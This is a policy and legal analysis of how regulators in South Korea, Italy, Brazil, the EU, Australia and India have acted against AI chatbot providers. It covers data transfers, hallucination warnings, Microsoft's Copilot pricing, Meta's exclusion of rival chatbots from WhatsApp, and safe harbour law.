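The data came from Kakao Pay, a Korean payment service. Apple had hired Alipay to help process payments and to score each customer on whether they had enough money to pay for App Store purchases. Kakao Pay sent Alipay data three times in 2018 to build the scoring model, then every day from June 2019 to May 2024, covering about 40 million people in all. People with Apple devices made up less than a fifth of Kakao Pay's registered users, but it sent data on its Android users too. The PIPC found that Kakao Pay had not obtained proper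 consent and imposed a penalty of 5.97 billion won, about $4.2 million. It also ordered Alipay to destroy the model because it considered the unlawful data the root of the problem.

Kakao Pay challenged the sanctions against it in court and lost. On 11 June 2026 the Seoul Administrative Court held that Kakao Pay's customers had consented to identity checks and billing, but not to the transfer of their data or its use in scoring (Sung, 2026, *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay*). The ruling supports the finding behind the deletion order, but it did not decide whether the PIPC may order deletion.

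Alipay's model produced a score rather than text or images, so it was not generative. Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer writing for the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, nevertheless treats the order as a precedent for AI developers, because deleting a model takes away the asset its developer hopes to profit from. Min notes that the US Federal Trade Commission has occasionally required the same, while European authorities have concentrated on the underlying data.

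The precedent would be hard to apply to a chatbot. Alipay built its model for one purpose with data from one company, so the PIPC could treat the whole model as a product of the violation. A general-purpose model learns from a huge mixture of sources, and the unlawful part may be small, so a regulator that ordered its destruction would have to justify removing everything else too. Deletion would also achieve little against DeepSeek, which publishes its models for download, because other people would keep their copies.

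DeepSeek had used prompts for training without offering users a way to refuse. The PIPC accepted an opt-out and the deletion of the prompts held by Volcano Engine, and its recommendations did not address the model itself.

### Cooperation, rulings and deterrence

Christakis and Raj (2026), in *DeepSeek One Year Later*, contrast the result in South Korea with that in Italy, where the ban was still in force a year later. They attribute DeepSeek's cooperation in South Korea partly to the PIPC's record of heavy penalties, which made its threat credible, and partly to the company's interest in the market. Ko Hak-soo, then the PIPC's chair, said in March 2025 that DeepSeek considered the Korean market important, according to Asia Business Daily. DeepSeek had told the Garante that it had no plans to enter the Italian market.

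The PIPC's method probably helped as well. It asked DeepSeek for a pause that the company could present as its own decision, and it kept talking to DeepSeek while the company made the changes. The request was also easy to grant. For ten weeks, access in South Korea was much the same as in Italy, with no app in the stores and a working website. The advantage of the Korean approach was that DeepSeek's Korean users afterwards got an opt-out, an age check and a policy they could read.

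DeepSeek might have made some of these changes without the PIPC's involvement. It added a section for European users to its privacy policy on 14 February 2025 and appointed an EU representative in late May, so it was also responding, more slowly, to regulators with whom it had not negotiated a return.

This method can leave legal questions untested in court. A company that accepts a recommendation has no reason to challenge it, so no judge has considered whether DeepSeek needed consent to send prompts to a cloud provider, or whether it could train on them. The Kakao Pay case reached a court because the PIPC had imposed a penalty worth contesting.

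The other drawback is weak deterrence. In 2023 the PIPC criticised OpenAI for an English-only privacy policy, a missing local representative and a mismatch with Korean age rules. In 2024 it told six large providers how to protect people's data in training. DeepSeek still launched in 2025 without a Korean policy, a representative or an age check. The April measures included no fine, so the next foreign provider could reasonably expect to launch first and correct its faults after the PIPC intervened. Larger penalties in other fields partly offset this. Meta, for instance, had to pay 21.6 billion won in November 2024 for inferring users' religious and political views to target advertising.

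Most companies carry out the PIPC's orders. In May 2026 it reported that organisations had completed 211 of the 222 corrective measures it had imposed in the second half of 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Personal Information Protection Commission*. That figure covers every industry and counts only faults the PIPC had already found. Generative AI providers did worse in a new review. Asia Business Daily's *Generative AI Privacy Policies Found Lacking* (2026) reports that the PIPC presented the results to 11 of them in March 2026 and called for greater transparency. When the PIPC followed up in September, DeepSeek was answering Korean users in Chinese.

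The PIPC has since extended the method. Under a plan that began in June 2026, it sorts data processing into high, medium and low risk and announces in advance which high-risk fields it will inspect, according to Shin & Kim's *개인정보위, 「예방 중심 개인정보 관리체계 전환 계획」 발표* (2026). The PIPC then issues correction recommendations and tracks whether companies follow them. Advance notice gives companies time to correct faults before an inspection. It helps less in the first weeks after a launch, when DeepSeek sent its users' prompts abroad.

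## Consumer law and chatbots that give false answers

The Garante left Ireland to decide whether ChatGPT's false statements about people broke the GDPR. Italy's consumer authority, the AGCM, examined whether the provider had warned customers that its chatbot could give false answers, without deciding whether a false answer is itself unlawful. By the end of April 2026 it had closed cases over such warnings against DeepSeek, the French company Mistral and Scaleup, the Turkish company behind the app NOVA AI.

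### How a missing warning becomes an unfair practice

The AGCM relied on three articles of the Consumer Code, a general statute from 2005. Article 20 bans conduct that falls short of professional diligence and is likely to distort consumers' economic behaviour. Article 21 covers traders who mislead consumers by what they say, and Article 22 covers those who omit or obscure information consumers need. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the European Consumer Centre in Italy (ECC-Net Italia), summarises all three in plain terms.

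The main source for the AGCM's reasoning against DeepSeek is a document from the communications regulator, AGCOM's *Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025), which quotes the opening notice at length. The AGCM reasoned that choosing DeepSeek over a competitor is a "commercial decision" under the Code, and that people can't make it knowingly unless they know the answers may be inaccurate or invented. Otherwise, it argued, they choose in the mistaken belief that they can fully rely on the chatbot, and they may act on that belief in later decisions about their health, money or legal affairs.

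The only notice in DeepSeek's chat window was "AI-generated, for reference only", in English even for people who wrote in Italian. The home, registration and login pages had no warning. DeepSeek acknowledged in its terms of use that answers could contain errors, but the terms were also in English, and users had to scroll to the bottom of the homepage to find the link. The AGCM treated this acknowledgement as proof that DeepSeek knew about the risk. It cited the three articles together, though the missing warnings fit Article 22 most directly.

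The Code applied to DeepSeek's chatbot even though the chatbot was free. In the NOVA AI case, the AGCM cited Italian court rulings that the Code also protects people who pay nothing, according to the law firm BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue* (2025). The firm adds that the EU's AI Act would not have required DeepSeek or Scaleup to warn users about hallucinations.

Mistral's best objection to this theory was that everyone knows AI systems hallucinate. Italian law judges a practice by its effect on a reasonably informed and attentive average consumer, and a trader hardly misleads such a person by omitting something they already know. The AGCM could have replied that people who know in general that chatbots make mistakes may still trust a particular fluent answer. It accepted Mistral's commitments without addressing the point, so nobody has tested the theory in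 a contested decision.

### Three sets of commitments

The AGCM wrote to DeepSeek on 2 April 2025 and received no reply, so it published the notice in its bulletin on 16 June. DeepSeek asked to see the file in late August, attended a hearing on 16 September and revised its offer twice, the last time on 21 November. The AGCM made the commitments binding on 16 December and announced the closure in its bulletin of 5 January 2026, as Reuters reported in *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments* (2026).

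DeepSeek argued that no provider can eliminate hallucinations and that its existing notices were enough. The AGCM accepted the first argument but preferred the new wording of the notices because it included the word "always" and referred openly to inaccuracies. According to ECC-Net Italia, the AGCM had also objected at the start that the chatbot answered a question about Tiananmen Square with "Let's talk about something else". The final decision does not mention this answer, which was evasive rather than false.

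The AGCM opened the Mistral case on 3 June 2025 and closed it on 17 February 2026. Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, had been in the Italian app stores since February 2025. The company argued that Italian consumer law did not apply until 29 May, when it began promoting Le Chat with the telecoms operator Iliad. It cited its untranslated terms as evidence that it had not sought Italian customers before then. This argument would have left the AGCM with five days of conduct to judge. The AGCM (2026) recorded the argument but did not rule on it.

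Scaleup also gave inconsistent descriptions of NOVA AI, which gives users access to chatbots made by other companies. Some mentioned only ChatGPT and Gemini, while others added Claude and DeepSeek. Scaleup did not specify which versions came with a paid plan, so customers could not tell whether the plan was better than the free one or than using the original chatbots directly.

All three companies agreed to place a permanent warning in Italian below the chat window and to improve what people see before they register or pay, according to AGCM's 30 April statement announcing the closures, *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026).

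| Company | Warning in the chat | Before registration or purchase | Other commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Always check the answers, which may contain inaccuracies; a further notice on medical, legal and financial answers | Same warning on the registration page; terms of use in Italian | Work to reduce hallucinations; train staff in Italian consumer law |
| Mistral | Le Chat can make mistakes; check the answers | Links to the Italian terms on the registration and login pages and in the app stores | Translate the whole website and help centre |
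| NOVA AI | Warning about hallucinations | Warning that answers may be unreliable; a description of each chatbot on offer | State that NOVA AI is only an interface and does not combine or process the chatbots' answers |

As a reseller, Scaleup could not offer to improve the models themselves, and only DeepSeek promised to reduce hallucinations.

DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out its commitments and 120 days to report on them. Mistral also had 120 days to report, and by December 2025 it had made every change except the translation of its website. A company that breaks its commitments faces a fine of €10,000 to €10 million, and the AGCM can suspend its business for up to thirty days for repeated breaches. The authority can also reopen a case if the facts change or the company supplied misleading information.

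DeepSeek had already begun making changes by 7 January 2026, when its website showed a longer warning in Italian than in English, according to The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026). The Italian warning appears when someone types in Italian, while the Italian terms appear when someone has an internet address in Italy. A person in Milan who writes in English therefore gets the Italian terms but not the Italian warning.

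### DeepSeek's different answers to two Italian authorities

Eight months after DeepSeek told the Garante that European law did not apply to it, its lawyers offered the AGCM the first national version of its service. The AGCM's decision records no objection from DeepSeek to the application of Italian law.

DeepSeek (2025) said in its written commitments that it was keen to cooperate and reach a shared solution. The Star wrote that complying could help the company expand. Fang Liang of the consultancy Concordia AI told the newspaper that the changes to the interface and terms were "relatively easy to implement". These remarks help explain why DeepSeek accepted the AGCM's terms, but not why it had refused to engage with the Garante.

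The two Italian measures are also hard to reconcile. The Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy, while the AGCM accepted DeepSeek's promises about how it would serve them and made those promises binding with no end date. Neither authority withdrew its measure to fit the other's. DeepSeek's promise to detect Italian internet addresses and show those users Italian terms also makes it much harder for the company to argue that it does not target Italy.

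### The communications regulator's objection

Because the disputed notices appeared online, the AGCM had to ask AGCOM for an opinion. AGCOM declined to give one and claimed jurisdiction itself. It considered DeepSeek a search engine built on generative AI, which would bring it under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms that AGCOM enforces in Italy.

The AGCM tested this by typing "Hi, how are you?" in Italian into Google and DeepSeek. Google returned results about a song by the singer Dalida, while DeepSeek replied that it was well and asked how the user was. When the AGCM switched on DeepSeek's search function and asked about Pythagoras' theorem, the chatbot answered from what it had learned in training without searching the web. The AGCM also pointed out that the DSA defines a search engine as a type of intermediary service, meaning one that transmits or stores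 other people's information, but AGCOM had not shown that DeepSeek was an intermediary.

AGCOM's description is reasonable when a user asks DeepSeek to search the web and combine what it finds, while the AGCM's fits most other uses. The dispute did not stop the AGCM, because the Consumer Code gives it sole power over unfair commercial practices, even when the same conduct breaks sector-specific rules. But AGCOM reserved the right to act under the DSA and repeated its position in the Mistral case, so a chatbot provider that settles with one regulator may still have to answer to the other.

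### Whether a warning changes anything

The AGCM judged the new warnings by their wording, language, colour, font and position. It concluded that they would let people make an informed choice about whether, when and how to use the chatbots. Neither the DeepSeek nor the Mistral decision cites any evidence from users. The companies can report to the AGCM that a banner is in place, but a screenshot would not show whether it leads people to check more answers.

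The AGCM reasoned that the warning affects which chatbot people choose. That is doubtful if every chatbot carries much the same warning. Reading that DeepSeek and Le Chat both make mistakes is useful, but it gives people no reason to prefer either. To compare them, people would need to know how often each is wrong on the kind of question they want to ask, and the commitments do not require the companies to publish error rates.

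A warning could still make people more careful after they have chosen a chatbot. But a permanent banner looks the same under a correct answer and a false one, so it doesn't help people decide which answers to check, and they may stop noticing it. DeepSeek's extra notice on medical, legal and financial answers is better designed because it appears beside the answers where a mistake could do most harm. A provider could easily run a controlled test by showing randomly chosen groups the same mixture of true and false answers, with either the old notice or the new one, and counting how often each group accepted the false answers.

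In its technical commitment, DeepSeek promised to address the errors themselves by filtering unreliable material from its training data and refining the model with specially written questions and answers. It also described a reward model, which scores the chatbot's answers during training and penalises invented ones. According to The Star, OpenAI researchers have blamed invented answers on training methods that encourage a model to guess when it should admit uncertainty, so the reward model is a sensible place to intervene. Live web search is meant to favour authoritative sources, but the user has to turn it on.

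It is hard to see how DeepSeek could breach this commitment, because the AGCM expects fewer hallucinations on average but its decision sets no starting rate, target or test. DeepSeek also described several of the measures, including the reward model and live search, as work it had already done. The AGCM considered the warnings and translations enough on their own to resolve its concerns and welcomed the technical work as an addition.

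Data protection law is stricter here, at least on paper, because it imposes a separate duty of accuracy. Consumer law also protects a chatbot's users, not the people it makes false statements about. If DeepSeek invents a criminal record for someone, the warning banner may make the reader more sceptical, but the person described gets no correction.

### Paying for Copilot

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) has used similar reasoning in a dispute over price. In October 2024 Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to the Personal and Family plans of Microsoft 365, its office software subscription, in Australia. It raised the yearly price of the Personal plan from A$109 to A$159 and of the Family plan from A$139 to A$179. Microsoft told subscribers with automatic renewal that they could pay the new price or cancel. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly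 misleading millions of Australians*, Microsoft still offered a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, but subscribers saw it only after they had started to cancel.

The ACCC sued Microsoft in the Federal Court in October 2025, alleging that the company had misled about 2.7 million customers. Reports from consumers had helped the regulator find the hidden plan. The maximum penalty for each breach is at least A$50 million, compared with €10 million for breaking commitments to the AGCM. Ten days after the ACCC sued, Microsoft apologised and offered refunds to almost three million subscribers, according to Dudley-Nicholson's *Microsoft offers refunds to 3 million Australians after AI subscription confusion*. The ACCC still described its claims as allegations in a later paper for the OECD, so the refunds do not appear to have ended the case.

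Italy and Britain followed in 2026. On 26 June the AGCM (2026) opened a case over the same subscriptions. It suspected that Microsoft had given customers fragmented information and moved them to the more expensive plan by default, which might also count as an aggressive practice because it restricted their freedom to choose. Microsoft promised to cooperate (Calatayud, *Microsoft Probed in Italy Over Pricing of AI Bundles*, 2026). Britain's CMA opened an investigation on 27 July and expects to give an update by the end of the year (CMA, *Microsoft consumer protection enforcement case*, 2026).

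Loss is easier to establish in cases about subscription pricing than in cases about hallucination. An Australian on the Personal plan who would have chosen Classic paid A$50 too much for the year, and Microsoft can refund it. A person who acted on a false answer from a free chatbot has no payment to recover and would have to prove the loss the answer caused. The AGCM's three settlements included no compensation.

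## Competition law and rival chatbots on WhatsApp

Meta built its chatbot, Meta AI, into WhatsApp, much as Microsoft added its assistant to software that people already paid for. In October 2025 Meta also announced a ban on other companies' general-purpose chatbots, which until then had been available in the app. Several of those companies complained, and over the next eight months Italy's AGCM, Brazil's CADE and the European Commission each issued an urgent order against Meta.

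### Likely abuse and lasting harm

Competition law punishes a company for abusing a dominant position, not for being large. In the EU the rule is Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which both the Commission and national authorities apply. Brazil's competition law of 2011 has a similar rule and presumes dominance once a company holds 20 percent of a market.

Proving abuse can take years. An authority can impose an interim measure sooner only if the conduct looks unlawful on a first examination and risks serious harm that a final decision could not repair. CADE looks for harm to the whole market, so a complainant's own losses are not enough.

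The authority decides before it has all the evidence, so it may be wrong. Carlos Jacques Vieira Gomes, the commissioner who handled Meta's appeal at CADE, took a rule for such decisions from a note that Juliette Caminade wrote for the OECD. As Gomes (2026) explains in *Opinion of the Reporting Commissioner*, an authority should act when *p* × (lasting harm from waiting) is greater than (1 − *p*) × (lasting harm from a wrong order), where *p* is the probability that the conduct is unlawful. CADE grants these orders sparingly. Gomes's staff found 80 cases in which someone had asked for one, and CADE had granted 26.

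The harm from waiting is larger in a young market, because people are still choosing which chatbot to use. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said he doubts people will use several assistants for the same kind of activity, such as work or leisure. If he is right, the assistant people try first has a lasting advantage. An authority that finds an abuse three years later can restore rivals' access, but it can't give them the users who settled on Meta AI in the meantime.

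### What Meta changed

Businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp through an interface called the WhatsApp Business API. A shop might use it to send order notifications. Chatbot companies used it to set up accounts that people could add as contacts and message without installing another app.

According to the Italian Competition Authority's interim decision (2025), Meta had encouraged AI chatbots on WhatsApp since 2022 and charged the companies behind them for conversations with users. Elcano, the Spanish company behind the chatbot Luzia, said it paid Meta about $5,000 a month at first and more than $1 million a month a little over a year later. On 1 November 2024, Meta made replies to users' messages free for all businesses, expressly including AI services.

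The new terms of 15 October 2025 barred AI companies from the interface if AI was the main thing they offered through it. A restaurant could still use a chatbot to take orders. The ban applied to newcomers from that day, while companies already on WhatsApp had until 15 January 2026 to leave. Meta reserved the right to decide "in its sole discretion" which services fell under the ban. OpenAI offered to share the cost of the infrastructure, and Elcano asked Meta to exempt at least some types of message, but neither proposal succeeded.

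### Italy

When the terms changed, the AGCM was already investigating Meta. It had opened the case on 22 July 2025, after Meta added Meta AI to WhatsApp that March. Meta had given its chatbot a permanent icon and a place in the search bar, while users had to find rival chatbots and add them as contacts. The AGCM suspected that Meta was using its strength in messaging to win customers for a separate product, a practice known as tying.

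On 25 November the AGCM extended the case to the new terms and began an interim procedure. On 16 December it heard Meta, OpenAI and Interaction, the Californian start-up behind the assistant Poke. It issued its order on 22 December, more than three weeks before the ban was due to apply to existing chatbots.

Its evidence shows that WhatsApp mattered to different companies for different reasons. Luzia started on messaging apps in April 2023 and had no app of its own until January 2024. Interaction built Poke entirely for messaging apps and relied mainly on WhatsApp in Europe. OpenAI had already made ChatGPT the world's most widely used chatbot through its website when it joined WhatsApp in December 2024. But an internal OpenAI document from June 2025 lists "counter Meta's distribution advantage" as one aim of the WhatsApp service. On average, that service had more users in Italy than in any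 other country.

Some of the best evidence came from Meta, which told investors in April 2025 that people used Meta AI more on WhatsApp than on any of Meta's other apps, and that a separate Meta AI app would matter most in the United States, where WhatsApp is not the leading messenger. In November 2025, Meta AI had between 500,000 and 1 million daily users on WhatsApp in Italy, and ChatGPT had between 50,000 and 500,000. The AGCM published only these ranges to protect business secrets, so the gap could be anywhere from almost zero to 950,000 users.

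The AGCM treated the ban as a possible refusal of access. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*, a legal commentary, connects this to the Android Auto judgment, in which the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a dispute that began when the AGCM fined Google for refusing to admit another company's app to its in-car system. Under that judgment, a dominant company that has built a platform for others to use can break the law by refusing access, even if a rival could survive without it. Meta had opened WhatsApp to chatbots and promoted it to their developers, so it was in a weaker position than if it had kept the app closed from the start.

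Meta called the Italian order "fundamentally flawed" (Republic World, *WhatsApp Told to End Contractual Terms That Could Shut Rival AI Chatbots*, 2025) but changed its terms. A new clause let AI companies continue serving WhatsApp users with Italian phone numbers. The ban was still due to take full effect everywhere else on 15 January.

### Brazil

Luzia and another assistant, Zapia, complained to CADE on 21 November 2025, four days before the AGCM extended its case. CADE's investigating arm, the General Superintendence, issued a preventive measure on 12 January 2026. The measure suspended the ban in Brazil and barred Meta from introducing new terms that would have similar effects, even indirectly. On 16 January, Meta reported that it was revising its terms to comply.

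Meta also challenged CADE's measure in court. The federal court in Brasília suspended the measure until CADE's tribunal could hear Meta's appeal, and Meta began applying its ban on rival chatbots in Brazil. On 3 March the judge, Adverci Rates Mendes de Abreu, reversed the suspension after concluding on re-examination that the measure was proportionate and that courts should defer to CADE's expertise in a regulated market.

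The tribunal unanimously rejected Meta's appeal the next day. Some chatbots had lost access by then, so Gomes clarified that Meta had to suspend its terms again and also, within five days, let those chatbots resume as before.

Gomes readily concluded that Meta was probably dominant. WhatsApp has around 150 million users in Brazil, and he thought its share was unlikely to be below 20 percent however the market was defined. He also noted that many Brazilian phone plans do not count WhatsApp traffic towards the customer's data allowance, so a chatbot is free to use inside WhatsApp but uses up data in its own app.

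### Meta's defence

Meta made two main arguments in all these cases. The first was that chatbots put "a strain on our systems". In Brazil it said it had designed the business interface for marketing, notifications, login codes and customer service. It made customer service messages free because it expected the same businesses to pay for the other kinds. Chatbots used the free category almost exclusively, generated more traffic than Meta had planned for, and brought in users who needed support. Meta linked three outages to chatbots.

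Gomes noted that Meta had listed the outages without giving any technical evidence that chatbots had caused them. He also asked why Meta had let existing chatbots stay for three months if the danger was urgent. That is a fair point, though a company may reasonably accept some strain to give its customers time to leave.

Another of CADE's answers is weaker. The General Superintendence observed on 12 January that nobody had reported damage to WhatsApp since the Italian order in December. But Meta was still allowing existing chatbots everywhere until 15 January, so the order had hardly changed the load. By March, Gomes had seven more weeks of Italian experience, but one country's chatbot traffic is weak evidence of how much strain chatbots caused when WhatsApp was open to them worldwide.

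Meta's other argument was that chatbot companies could reach people through their own apps and websites. It offered to let them send automatic replies until April 2026 directing WhatsApp users elsewhere, and it gave CADE figures on how many people used Luzia's and Zapia's own apps. It also cited earlier CADE decisions that allow a company to refuse access to its own interface for good reason.

This argument is strongest against OpenAI, because most of its users can reach it without WhatsApp. It is weaker against a company that built its business on the app after Meta had invited it in. Gomes left the user figures for the main investigation and said CADE could revise the measure if people turned out to mostly use the chatbots' own apps. In April, CADE was asking large users of WhatsApp's API for information, according to *Brazil's CADE queries WhatsApp clients over API access, AI chatbot distribution*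 (Baumert, 2026).

### A fee instead of a ban

After the Italian order, Meta said it would charge chatbot companies in Italy. Gomes cited press reports that put the fee at about five euro cents a message, and advised the General Superintendence to study whether a fee could exclude rivals as effectively as a ban. On 4 March, the day of his opinion, Meta announced that chatbots could return to WhatsApp in the rest of the European Economic Area (EEA) if they paid.

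A small fee per message adds up quickly for a chatbot, which may answer dozens of questions in one conversation. At five cents per message, sending one person ten replies a day would cost the provider about €15 a month, and many of these chatbots are free to use. Meta AI does not pay this fee.

Meta also began charging in Brazil, where it classed the chatbots' replies as marketing messages. It argued that CADE had prohibited it from excluding chatbots, not from charging them, and that its prices were reasonable and similar to those of other platforms. CADE rejected these arguments in April. Gomes relied on the idea of a constructive refusal to deal, in which a company formally offers access but on terms so costly that rivals can't accept them. The clause against new terms with similar effects made CADE's case easier, because CADE did not have to prove a separate abuse.

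The European Commission had opened its own investigation on 4 December 2025. In February 2026 it sent Meta formal objections to the ban, then sent new ones after Meta replaced the ban with a fee. According to the Commission's *WhatsApp soll zugänglich bleiben für KI-Assistenten anderer Anbieter* (2026), published on 15 April, the fee appeared to have the same effect as the ban. In May, Meta offered a month of free access, as Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* reported.

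On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms in force before 15 October 2025. The order lasts until the Commission finishes its investigation, or until June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10 percent of its annual turnover and add penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. The daily penalty could reach about €20 million, based on Meta's 2024 turnover of about €152 billion. CADE's daily fine is roughly $45,000, which a company of Meta's size could pay indefinitely.

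The Commission published the full decision on 20 October. According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's claims that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressure justified excluding them and that the fees had restored meaningful access. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, had said in June that the fee was too high for competitors to sustain (Ribera, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, 2026).

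Meta replied that the Commission was letting "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free, at the expense of European businesses that pay for it (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The complaint has some force, because free access had existed for less than a year before the ban and Luzia had grown while paying. The Commission could have capped the fee or given free access only to small companies, but it would then have had to decide on a fair price before investigating Meta's costs. Returning to the earlier terms avoided that. However, an interim order lasting up to three years could give rivals most of what they would get from winning the case.

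Meta has challenged the order in the EU's General Court. Slaughter and May, the law firm representing Meta, says the company filed the appeal in August 2026 and that the Commission had used this power only once before under current EU competition law.

The EU's newer law for large platforms, the Digital Markets Act, also covers Meta. But the act sets out a fixed list of duties, and Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* explains that none of them fitted the WhatsApp ban. The duty to open messaging services, for instance, benefits rival messengers rather than chatbots. The Commission instead used Article 102, which is decades older and much less specific.

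### Market studies

Competition authorities also publish market studies, which describe how a sector works and where problems may arise but do not require companies to change their behaviour. Britain's CMA published its first study of the large AI models behind chatbots in 2023, and the Commission issued a policy brief on generative AI in 2024. South Korea's Fair Trade Commission and India's Competition Commission have published studies of AI and competition.

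CADE had published no such study when it acted against Meta. It did not need one because its 2011 law already covered the conduct and the complainants supplied most of the facts, but it started with less knowledge of the market. The General Superintendence did not settle the boundaries of the relevant markets, and Gomes provisionally used the complainants' definitions. A study might have given CADE its own figures on how Brazilians reach chatbots, which was the main fact in dispute.

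### Who moved first

| Authority | Interim order | Days after the new terms | Where it applied | Result on the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGCM | 22 December 2025 | 68 | Italy | Meta announced a fee after the order |
| CADE | 12 January 2026 | 89 | Brazil | CADE ruled in April 2026 that it broke the order |
| European Commission | 9 June 2026 | 237 | The whole EEA | Free access restored by order |

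The AGCM started the first case and issued the first order, and it said in July 2025 that it was working closely with the Commission. Interaction, the French start-up Agentik and a Spanish company also complained directly to the Commission (Foo, 2026, *Meta ordered by EU to allow rival AI chatbots back on WhatsApp*). The Commission would therefore probably have investigated the ban without the Italian case, but Italian users and chatbot companies would have had no protection in January.

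The Commission initially left Italy out of its investigation because the AGCM already had a case there, but added it on 15 April 2026. The AGCM therefore lost jurisdiction and announced on 8 June that it had closed its proceedings (Armellini, 2026, *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot*). The Commission issued its order the next day. The authorities agreed on the transfer while both investigations were open, unlike in the Garante's case against OpenAI.

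CADE's case was more independent. It began with a complaint from companies active in Brazil, and CADE ruled against the fee seven weeks before the Commission did. Gomes called the AGCM a pioneer and used its order to support his own, so the Italian decision influenced Brazil, where it had no legal force.

### What rivals got back

ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp on 13 July 2026, almost six months after Meta removed it and five weeks after the Commission's order. Only some users could reach it at first, according to Notebookcheck. OpenAI brought it back only in the EEA, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe after EU forces Meta*. It did not return in Brazil, although CADE had already ruled that chatbots must have free access there. OpenAI may have trusted the European order more because it carried much larger penalties and could last until 2029. Neither order covers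 India, which has more WhatsApp users than any other country.

OpenAI could withstand months without access to WhatsApp. When it announced its withdrawal in October 2025, it directed its WhatsApp users to the ChatGPT app and said that more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp, according to WABetaInfo's *Europe orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI assistants for free*. Smaller companies had more to lose, and the orders were meant chiefly to protect them. Comparing the number of people who used Luzia, Zapia and Poke before January 2026 with the number who use them now would show whether the orders came in time.

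WhatsApp also still favours Meta's chatbot over the rivals that have returned. Users must look for rivals as contacts, while Meta AI keeps its icon and its place in the search bar. This advantage was the AGCM's original concern in July 2025. Reuters reported that the Commission had taken over the issue, but the Commission's announcements in April and June cover only access to the business interface. It is therefore unclear whether any authority is still examining how Meta built its own assistant into WhatsApp.

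## Laws on online content: India and Turkey

Laws on online content let governments order a chatbot's answers removed. Italy's consumer authority did not do this when it made DeepSeek warn users that its answers could be wrong. India has applied content law to chatbots mainly by threatening to withdraw safe harbour from the platforms that carry them, while Turkish courts have ordered particular posts blocked.

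### Safe harbour under Section 79

Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act, 2000 provides a safe harbour for "intermediaries", which Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026) defines as anyone who receives, stores or sends electronic records on behalf of another person. These include telecoms operators, search engines, web hosts, online marketplaces and social networks.

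An intermediary keeps its immunity only while it meets the conditions that Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026) lists:

- It does not start the transmission, choose who receives it or change the content.
- It exercises due diligence and follows the government's rules.
- It does not help anyone commit an unlawful act with the content.
- It removes unlawful content once it learns of it from a court order or a government notice.

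India's government set out the due diligence duties in its IT Rules of 2021. Intermediaries must publish their terms of use, remind users of them regularly and remove unlawful material by fixed deadlines. Social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India have extra duties.

A platform that loses safe harbour is liable only if someone sues or prosecutes it and proves that the content was unlawful. The threat is still serious, because a large platform carries far more posts than it could defend in court, and its managers may face criminal charges as well as lawsuits.

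### Why a chatbot fits badly

A chatbot arguably meets the first two parts of the passivity test, because the user starts the exchange and is the only person who receives the reply. It has trouble meeting the third because it writes the reply itself. Section 79 also covers only other people's content, and it is hard to attribute ChatGPT's answers to anyone but OpenAI.

Indian courts distinguished between passive and active intermediaries before chatbots arrived. Supreme Court Observer's *Controversy over Grok's images* cites two Delhi High Court cases, one against MySpace in 2016 and one brought by the shoe designer Christian Louboutin in 2018, and explains that an active intermediary may lose its immunity. A chatbot looks very active by that standard because, although users write the prompts, the company controls the training data, the model's settings and the filters that shape each answer.

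A provider could reply that its chatbot produces content only when a user asks for it. This defence is strongest when the chatbot searches the web and repeats what it finds, much as a search engine does, and weakest when it invents an accusation.

In July 2026 an Indian member of parliament asked the government whether chatbots were intermediaries, and whether it would issue guidelines distinguishing AI that gives access to other people's content from AI that generates its own. Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, answered that a chatbot's status depended on "the nature of the service provided" and its functions, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). He did not promise guidelines, so the courts will probably have to decide.

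If OpenAI is not an intermediary when it runs ChatGPT, it has no safe harbour immunity, and a person defamed by ChatGPT's output could sue it directly. But the government could not use the takedown deadlines in the 2021 rules against OpenAI, because those rules bind intermediaries. The government has more leverage over Google and X, which also run platforms that clearly need safe harbour, because it can put pressure on the platform to get the company to change its chatbot.

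Takedown notices are also hard to apply to chatbots. A notice identifies a post or page that the platform can delete, but a private chatbot answer appears on one person's screen, and the model may give a similar answer to the next person who asks. To comply in any useful way, the provider would have to filter the topic or retrain the model, which affects far more speech than deleting one post.

### The advisory of March 2024

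On 1 March 2024 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) issued an advisory telling platforms to obtain the government's "explicit permission" before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models to people in India. The advisory followed an answer Google's Gemini gave to a journalist's question about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) describes it as part of a wider effort to scrutinize foreign technology companies before the national elections.

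The advisory also told platforms to label such models as fallible, show users a warning pop-up that they had to accept, and embed metadata in AI-generated content so that officials could trace it. It built on a December 2023 advisory about deepfakes, according to JSA's *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models*. The permission requirement went much further than the rest, as it would have created a licensing system for AI models, which no Indian statute provided for.

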